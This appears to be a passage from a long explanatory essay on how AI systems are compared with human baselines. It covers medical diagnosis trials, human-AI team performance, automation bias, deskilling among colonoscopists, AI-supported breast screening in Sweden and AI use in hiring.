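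None of these studies tested MAI-DxO, and in each one the developers of the system being tested ran the comparison. Still, the results suggest that AI does outperform doctors at diagnosing hard cases from written records, and that much of the fourfold gap comes from the choice of doctors and the tools they couldn't use.

Researchers still compare AI with doctors working closed-book. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compares an AI system with nine doctors on 110 rare-disease cases. The doctors had no references or tools, while the AI system included GraphRAG, a technique that lets a language model retrieve facts from a structured database.

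Doctors without AI are also becoming an outdated baseline. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, more than 81 percent of physicians said they used AI in their practice, up from 38 percent in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. Their most common uses were summarising research and writing notes. But *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians now also put millions of clinical questions to AI tools every week, while researchers test those tools mostly on hypothetical or exam-style questions. A hospital considering buying a system will increasingly need to compare it with doctors who already have a chatbot.

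### How researchers measure human performance

Weak human baselines are common in AI research. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist to review 115 human baselines. It concludes that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" results. It recommends that researchers follow the checklist when they design, carry out and report a baseline.

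Reports often omit basic facts about human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Readers of the other 48 can't tell how long people had for each picture.

Microsoft's study is much better documented than that, but its baseline is uneven:

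- **Sampling.** The 21 doctors produced 764 diagnoses, and each saw the cases in random order. Nori and colleagues don't explain how they found these doctors or whether they are typical.
- **Expertise.** The doctors were experienced, but they were generalists facing cases that usually end up with specialists.
- **Incentives.** Nori and colleagues mention neither pay nor any reward for a correct answer. They set no time limit but asked the doctors to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The doctors spent 11.8 minutes on an average case.
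- **Equal conditions.** Both sides had the same opening text, gatekeeper and grading. MAI-DxO could send several questions at once while the doctors sent them singly, but a rerun without this advantage left its accuracy unchanged at 83.9 percent on the 56 newest cases. The closed-book rule is the serious problem.
- **Uncertainty.** The doctors' average comes without a margin of error. Their 764 answers aren't independent, because they concern only 56 patients. Even if they carried no more information than 56 independent answers, the margin would be about 10 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.
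- **Reporting.** Nori and colleagues disclose the rule, their reasons for it and its main drawbacks, along with the doctors' experience, time and spending.

The last of these is the subject of STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for companies that test their models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A company that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them and got them to perform, what they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. Microsoft's study would satisfy most of this. But McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company can comply fully even if its baseline is far too easy to beat.

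Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) go further in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and specify who the humans should be. To measure how close AI is to general human ability, they propose comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They would then rank each system within that sample on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning.

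That baseline is sensible for their purpose but poor for choosing a diagnostic system, because most adults would solve almost none of the journal's cases and nearly any chatbot would look very good by comparison. Burnell and colleagues say that such tests can't replace a trial of the system in the job it will do.

A baseline can also be made of people at their best. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, used 24 researchers with relevant experience as its baseline. They were paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. At least two then attempted each task with the same time and computing power as the AI, and only the best attempt counted.

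The doctors in Microsoft's comparison would have scored much higher if a case counted as solved whenever at least one of them got it right. About 14 doctors tried each of the 56 cases. If each had a 20 percent chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, at least one doctor would have been right in 95 percent of the cases. The true figure is surely lower, because most doctors get the hardest cases wrong. A patient would also need to know which of the 14 to believe. Hospital teams try to work out roughly that when they discuss a difficult patient, and the average score of doctors working alone doesn't measure how well they do it.

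### The volunteers on Reddit

An earlier study had an even easier baseline. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers to 195 questions posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers. Reviewers rated 78 percent of the chatbot's answers and 22 percent of the doctors' as good or very good. They rated 45 percent of the chatbot's answers and 5 percent of the doctors' as empathetic.

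In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) downloaded the answers and found that the doctors averaged 52 words and the chatbot 211. When one person asked whether to worry about arm pain when sneezing, the doctor's whole reply was "The answer simply is no.." Another doctor advised someone to stop googling. These doctors were answering strangers on a web forum, not seeing patients in a clinic.

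Collins doesn't count this against the chatbot. He thinks people arguing about replacing doctors picture an ideal doctor with a good bedside manner, whereas benchmarks use the doctors who took part. For someone about to post on Reddit, the curt volunteer is the realistic alternative, and the study suggests that ChatGPT would have given a fuller and kinder answer. The study doesn't support the same conclusion about someone with a clinic appointment. Reviewers' ratings also can't establish whether anyone's health improved.

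### When the alternative is no doctor

Many people cannot see a doctor at all. King and Nori write that billions of people face barriers to better health, including late and inaccurate diagnoses. Nori and colleagues suggest that cheap, accurate diagnosis could help most where doctors are scarce. They add that smartphone tools might eventually advise patients directly, if the developers can demonstrate safety and protect privacy.

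This argument uses the no-service baseline, so the system has to improve on what would happen to these people without it, and the doctors' 20 percent no longer matters. Without the system, people might wait, ask a pharmacist or a relative, search the web, or travel a long way to a clinic, and many would recover on their own. Burnell and colleagues' educated adults would be a useful comparison here after all, if they had a search engine and their own symptoms to describe.

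Microsoft's benchmark provides little of the evidence this requires. Its gatekeeper answers in clinical language from a complete file, whereas a frightened person at home may leave out the important symptom. MAI-DxO can also order any test. In one published example it ordered a CT-guided biopsy and a genetic test on the tissue, which are unlikely to be available in a village without a doctor. Nori and colleagues also built a version that can only ask questions, and its performance is more relevant to a smartphone tool than the 85 percent figure.

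A correct diagnosis also helps only if somebody can act on it. Suppose that 1,000 people in a remote district have a lasting cough and 30 of them have tuberculosis. An AI system flags 24 of the 30, along with 97 people who don't have the disease. If the nearest laboratory can test only 40 people and picks them at random from those flagged, it will find about 8 cases. Without the system, testing 40 of the 1,000 at random would find about one. The system is well worth having, but 22 people still have undiagnosed tuberculosis, and a second laboratory technician might help them more than a better model would.

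The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that gave the system to some districts and not others, then compared deaths, recoveries, needless treatment and delays in seeking care. King and Nori agree that evidence from real clinical settings must come before any broad release, and MAI-DxO is not approved for clinical use.

Buckley and colleagues came closer to a no-service test by giving CaBot referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses had remained unexplained after extensive investigation, and who had then applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme. The network later established a diagnosis for 26 of them, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13. For the other 46 the network had only a best hypothesis, so CaBot may not have been right in the 33 cases where it agreed. Because ordinary care had failed all these patients, a list of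 suggestions could be valuable even if half were wrong, as long as a specialist checked it, but it might be dangerous for a patient who had nobody to do so.

Somebody also has to decide that the realistic alternative to the AI system is seeing no doctor at all. McNeilly could judge his own alternative when he asked an AI system about his road, because he knew he wouldn't hire a lawyer. Microsoft counts more than 50 million health-related sessions a day on its consumer products, and many of the users have presumably made a similar choice. They can judge their own alternatives better than a company can, though not necessarily the quality of the advice.

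The choice is different when a health ministry or an insurer makes it for patients. A district may lack a doctor because nobody will work there at any affordable salary, or because the ministry prefers to spend the money elsewhere. In the second case, the ministry has created the baseline that makes its purchase look good. The company selling the system also benefits when the alternatives look bleak. Doctors have the opposite interest, and nearly half of those in the American survey strongly oppose letting patients use AI to interpret scans or pathology results without a physician.

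An app justified by the needs of people without doctors will also reach people who have them. Some of these users will skip an appointment because the app reassured them, and for them the fair comparison is with the doctor they would have seen. A developer could ask users what they would have done without the app and report results separately for those who would have seen a doctor and those who wouldn't. A ministry could publish how many nurses, telephone consultations or trips to the nearest clinic the same money would buy, and let residents compare those options with the app.

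## Doctors working with AI

Hospitals that buy diagnostic AI mostly give it to their doctors rather than let it treat patients alone. A comparison such as the one between MAI-DxO and 21 doctors can't predict how well that will work, because patients' care depends on what the doctor decides after seeing the system's answer. The doctor may ignore good advice, accept bad advice, or examine the case less carefully because the system is also being used.

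### Two comparisons for every team

Let H be the accuracy of a person working alone, A the accuracy of the AI system alone, and T the accuracy of a human-AI team, in which the two produce one decision together. Two differences then describe how the team is doing:

- Benefit to the human = T − H
- Complementarity = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of H and A

The AI system helps the person if the two together perform better than the person alone. The team shows complementarity only if it also performs better than the AI system alone.

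*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The AI system was right 73 percent of the time, and people who saw its predictions were right 69 percent of the time. Seeing the predictions made people 14 percentage points more accurate, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI system alone (a complementarity of −4).

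The same researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds. The AI system was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people working with the AI system were right 90 percent of the time. The team therefore did 9 points better than people alone, who were also more accurate than the AI system. So the accuracy of the AI system doesn't determine how accurate the team will be.

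A person and an AI system can gain from working together only when they disagree and the person picks the right answer. If their errors were completely correlated, they would never disagree. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48 percent of reviews, and the system would be right in 69 percent of those cases. A person who picks the right answer in fewer than 69 percent of disagreements would do better by always following the system. The people in the experiment seem to have picked it about 60 percent of the time.

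The relevant difference depends on the hospital's options. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, the choice is between a doctor with the system and a doctor without it, so T − H is enough. If the system could work alone, the hospital also needs to know whether adding a doctor improves accuracy. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product makes doctors 14 points more accurate even though the product would be more accurate without them.

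### Trials with doctors

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Unlike the doctors in Microsoft's test, all the doctors could use their normal references, including Google. Half of them could also use GPT-4. Graders, who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps.

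The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, far higher than the doctors who used it.

The 92 percent should be read with caution, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own. Clinicians had also prepared the case summaries, so the model didn't have to question a patient or decide which details to record. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as a case for diagnosis without a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the margin of error for the doctors' benefit runs from −4 to +8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It adds that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted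 their first impression.

Doctors working with AI have done better in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors, but changed how the doctors worked with the AI. Their customised version of GPT-4 gave its own opinion, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's and criticised both. Some doctors consulted the system from the start, and others wrote down their own answers first.

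| Average or median score | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(The abstract of the second trial gives 90 percent for AI alone.) The doctors now clearly benefit, by 7 to 10 points. Complementarity is still slightly negative, although the small gap between the teams and AI alone could be due to chance. Part of the 7-point gain may come from thinking about a case twice, since those doctors were revising their own earlier answers, but that can't explain the gain of the doctors who had the system from the start.

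Everett and colleagues told the system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. So a doctor who shows a language model her diagnosis may learn very little if it agrees with her. It would be safer to get the system's opinion first.

The evidence on treatment decisions is similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), with GPT-4, they also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in about 75 percent of consultations with AI and 62 percent without it, after statistical adjustment.

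The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 that used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers built cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and asked 101 American generalists to write a plan for each of six patients. Each doctor wrote two plans with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and a plan lost points for including harmful actions or leaving out important ones.

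The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4, which implies that the doctors and the model missed different things.

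That is encouraging, but no doctor produced those combined plans. The calculation also uses GPT-5.4's answers to whatever the doctors asked, and the model might have done better with the researchers' instructions. A doctor who copies down every recommendation also isn't checking any of them. Copying works well on this test partly because omissions account for more than 80 percent of the models' severe errors.

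A model can also be paired with another model instead of a doctor. Wu and colleagues had models review each other's plans, and found that a model from another company was generally a better reviewer than the model that had written the plan. They attribute this to different companies' models making partly uncorrelated errors. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

The same study also assessed a plan of doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 25 percent for the individual models. These percentages come from the specialists' ratings and don't measure what happened to patients. The patients also had a doctor, who had asked a specialist for help. But where the specialist would take months to answer, the alternative to AI may be closer to doing nothing in the meantime than to getting the specialist's advice.

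### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for every experiment published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the human alone, the AI system alone and the team. They found 106, in medicine and many other fields, and combined their results. To put different kinds of score on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. The result is called Hedges' g:

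g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

Human-AI teams scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher than humans alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team therefore does better than about 74 percent of people working alone. But the teams scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of their two members, so on the measures studied it would have been better to use the stronger member alone.

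| Experiments | Team against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI system stronger than the human | −0.54 |
| Human stronger than the AI system | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since few experiments tested them. The last two rows matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, as with the birds. People who are worse may miss the system's mistakes and overrule it when it is right. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit this pattern.

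This is a problem for plans to make an improving AI system safe by having a person check its answers. As the system improves, more tasks move from the last row of the table to the one above it. An employer may still need the checker for legal reasons or to catch rare disasters that an average doesn't reveal, but can't assume that the checker improves the average decision.

In more than 95 percent of the experiments, the human made the final decision after seeing the system's input, and this design may be part of the problem. Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the system in advance. They averaged +0.22, which again could be due to chance.

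In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, such as chatbots, in which AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 420 papers, human-AI teams averaged +0.53 against humans alone and −0.35 against the better of humans alone or AI alone. The pattern from the older experiments has therefore held even though AI has improved greatly. Teams that divided the work did better in both comparisons, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory because those teams may have differed in other ways.

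Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included a score for the AI system working alone. The rest can show whether AI improves people's performance, but not whether people working with AI do better than AI alone. The update also used an automated method, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. They used a model from a different family to check more, but acknowledge that the two kinds of model may make similar errors.

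### Trusting too much and too little

When a person has the last word, the difference between the team and the AI system alone comes entirely from overrides:

T − A = share of cases in which the person corrects the system − share in which the person overrules a correct answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces the first share. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

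The experts, too, got nearly a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the system's suggestion was correct. If the system were right 90 percent of the time, then by these figures the experts would be right about 78 percent of the time and the beginners 74 percent. Both groups would do worse than the system because they would too often accept its wrong suggestions and reject its correct ones.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70 percent did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for half the doctors, and those doctors scored significantly lower. The course may have made the doctors more careful, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

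People checking an AI system are probably less likely to accept its mistakes if they have information the system lacks, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when they resisted wrong scores. A doctor reading the same written summary as the chatbot has no such extra information.

Ignoring good advice raises the second share, and it seems to be at least as common. A study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, clearly shows the radiologist and computer scientist's problem. The AI system was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at distinguishing abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones, yet its help didn't improve their average accuracy. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave its output too little weight. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*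 (2026), doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI system's corrected it in only 35 to 47 percent of cases. In some of the other cases, the system may have been wrong too. Doctors occasionally abandoned a correct diagnosis for the system's incorrect one, but the corrections outweighed these losses for every senior doctor.

Telling doctors to trust AI more, or less, therefore fixes one mistake by making the other worse. They need to know which advice to trust. Explanations might help, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that they made no significant difference. Their 2026 update found that people benefited more when the system gave explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* suggests that the format of the explanation matters.

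Rajpurkar proposes instead that AI read the scans on which it is confident and doctors read the rest, with the AI's opinion available only when the doctor is unsure. His team found that AI helped doctors most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, and that an uncertain AI made their performance worse.

People may also make less effort when a machine shares the decision. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a mathematical model of this by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. In the model, a better AI system can leave an organisation worse off if employees respond by paying less attention. In a hypothetical case, a system misses 10 of every 100 tumours, and a radiologist who checks carefully catches 6 of those, so 4 are missed. The hospital then upgrades to a version that misses only 6, but the radiologist has stopped expecting mistakes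 and catches only 1, so 5 are missed.

Athey suggests that an organisation may sometimes want to leave a person in charge even if the machine decides better, because people make more effort to inform themselves when they have the authority to decide. Her model shows only that this can happen. Whether it happens in a particular hospital depends on how much attention its doctors lose when the machine is in charge, which someone would have to measure.

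### Breast screening in Sweden

A hospital doesn't need to separate these effects if it can measure their combined result. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers compared two complete ways of working, rather than comparing an AI system against a doctor. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's full results.

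Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
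| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported group had a higher detection rate without more false alarms. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the interim results, radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do.

The last row shows the main outcome. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse, and the upper end of the margin just meets that test. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography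 screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it says AI reduces the rate by 12 percent.

The improvement in detection is also less impressive than it looks. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76. Because assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been found before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, or about 33 fewer at the most favourable end of the margin of error.

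Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been slower-growing ones, which would have been found later or never. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some women for tumours that would never have harmed them. Following the women for longer could help distinguish the two. The interval cancer counts look reassuring, with 75 invasive cancers in the AI group against 89, and 38 larger or more advanced ones against 48, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

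Even so, this is much better evidence for a deployment decision than a contest between AI and radiologists would be, because a health service has to choose between ways of organising its screening. The AI group's results already include the effects of any automation bias, neglected advice or loss of attention among the radiologists using AI. They also include any benefit from sorting the mammograms, which a contest on individual images would not measure.

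The human baseline is also demanding: two radiologists doing their real job with their normal equipment. Missing outcomes, which spoil comparisons with bail judges, are less of a problem here because a cancer that both the system and the radiologist miss will often be diagnosed before the next screening, as an interval cancer. Premise 3 of the better-than-human argument also holds, since Sweden invites the same women to screening regardless of who reads their mammograms.

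The trial doesn't show complementarity, because no group used AI alone. The system might have done just as well without the radiologists, or much worse. Sweden didn't need to know which to decide whether AI-supported reading could replace its standard procedure, but it would need to know before letting AI read scans without any radiologist.

A randomized trial also provides evidence only about the arrangement it tested. A hospital that uses another system, gives radiologists less time or has more mammograms read by only one radiologist would be adopting an arrangement the trial did not test. Radiologists may also behave differently after several years with AI than they did in the trial.

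### When doctors get used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, and a review of 20 randomized trials found that using these systems raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

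Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed on days when AI was off. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

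| | Examinations in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it a few months earlier, although this difference, unlike the 6-point fall without AI, could be chance. Comparing only the last two rows leaves out that earlier rate and makes AI appear to raise detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy may have the same flaw. If doctors in the control group had already become used to AI, they weren't a fair sample of ordinary practice, and part of the apparent gain came from their getting worse.

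The study has serious limits. The researchers didn't assign anyone at random to the periods before and after, and the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that adjusting for age and sex wouldn't remove. Either change would lower detection both with and without AI, and detection did fall in both cases.

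Other details are hard to explain by lost skill alone. Detection rates fell by 15 points among the five women doctors and by only 3 among the 14 men. They also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. A study by Okumura and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite of lost skill, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls its result "a reassuring signal".

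Three months also seems too short for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. If the cause is inattention, doctors might recover quickly once they know they are on their own, but new doctors who have always worked with AI would have no earlier skill to recover.

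If the effect is real, a hospital has two human baselines, H₀ before deployment and H₁ afterwards, and the fair test of the purchase is T − H₀. With the Polish figures, AI appears to raise performance by 2.9 points compared with H₁ but lower it by 3.1 points compared with H₀. The same problem applies to later products, because a system that narrowly beats doctors in 2030 may be beating doctors whom an earlier system made worse.

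The loss matters most when the system is unavailable. If a clinic has AI for a share p of its examinations, its average detection rate is pT + (1 − p)H₁, which is higher than H₀ only if

p > (H₀ − H₁) ÷ (T − H₁)

Suppose a clinic's doctors used to find adenomas in 28 percent of patients, and now find them in 32 percent with AI and 22 percent without it. Patients gain on average only if the doctors use AI in more than 60 percent of examinations. A clinic with reliable equipment would easily exceed that share, but one that bought AI for its main site might not if the same doctors also worked elsewhere without it.

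Doctors who have lost the habit of looking will also be worse at noticing what the system misses, so T may fall too, and a trial that ended after a few months wouldn't show it. Hospitals can guard against this by measuring their doctors' unaided performance, H₀, before they install anything, because they can't find it out later by switching the system off. They can also keep some AI-free days afterwards, as the Polish clinics did, as long as care on those days isn't too much worse.

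## AI interviewers and screeners against recruiters

Employers use AI to sort résumés, score tests and, more recently, interview applicants by phone. Bertrand and Mullainathan found racial bias in callbacks, which makes recruiters look like a weak baseline. The best evidence for AI in hiring comes from a large randomized experiment in which AI took over one part of the recruiter's job completely.

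### The interview experiment

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. PSG was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and gave the other 13,396 a choice between the two.

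The AI agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which listed up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. Human recruiters reviewed the interviews and tests and made every hiring decision, including for applicants the AI had interviewed.

| Share of applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
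|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Applicant started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Applicant was still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Chance can't explain these differences. For every 10,000 applications, AI interviews led to about 80 more hires who were still in the job a month later. When Jabarian and Henkel asked PSG's recruiters to predict retention, only 13 percent thought it would be higher with AI, while 48 percent thought it would be lower.

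The additional hires seem to have been as good as the others, which suggests that PSG had been missing some suitable applicants. About 82 percent of those who started work stayed for a month, whether AI or a recruiter had interviewed them. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who started after an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.) In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

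One likely reason is that the AI covered more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of those by recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant failed some requirement. Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards applicants they hadn't interviewed, since they gave fewer low scores and more medium ones after AI interviews. If so, the retention figures suggest that the leniency did no harm.

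This comparison is fairer than many others because the baseline is recruiters doing their normal work, and the results include the 5 percent of AI interviews that ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI and the 7 percent in which the system failed. By contrast, an experiment in *Better Together* (2025) on whether an AI interview report helps recruiters included only the 1,108 of 4,323 applicants who had completed the AI interview, so its results leave out anyone the interview put off.

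Still, Jabarian and Henkel studied one company, one country and one kind of job, and followed people for only a month. Jabarian, who accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, thinks voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, which reduces the savings. The result also came from people and AI dividing the work, so it supports handing over the interview but not the hiring decision.

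When PSG let applicants choose between an AI interviewer and a recruiter, 78 percent chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses the same experiment to model employers who treat this choice as a clue to ability. In this model, weaker applicants do worse than they would if employers assigned interviewers at random.

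### Audits of résumé screening

Unlike PSG's interviewer, a résumé screener can reject people before any recruiter sees them. Recent audits of language models used as screeners mostly test for bias, and they don't test recruiters on the same task.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans, and the model decided whether each should get a phone call. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

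Gao and colleagues took their human baseline, a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names, from a field experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The two designs are similar, but the companies responded to different applications, several years earlier, and some of them probably used screening software. A small gap also doesn't show that a model chooses well, because a model that picked applicants at random would have no gap.

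*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports bias in the opposite direction. In tests of six freely downloadable models, assertive wording in a job posting lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's gender or race, whereas Gao and colleagues conveyed race through names. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on what the employer puts in the prompt. This audit also tested only models, not recruiters.

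*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, found little discrimination on average, although the model gave the same evidence of skill different weight in different demographic groups. The paper explains how to run the same experiment on human recruiters, which would supply the missing human baseline.

The largest audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined real decisions on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The data came from pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the software didn't recommend. It recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from white applicants. That gap is within the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which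 each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

Pooling the jobs hid larger gaps in some of them. In 11 percent of positions, Black applicants' selection rate fell below the guideline by more than chance would explain, and a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Bommasani and colleagues didn't have recruiters' decisions on the same applicants, so the audit can't show whether pymetrics made hiring more or less fair.

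### When many employers use one system

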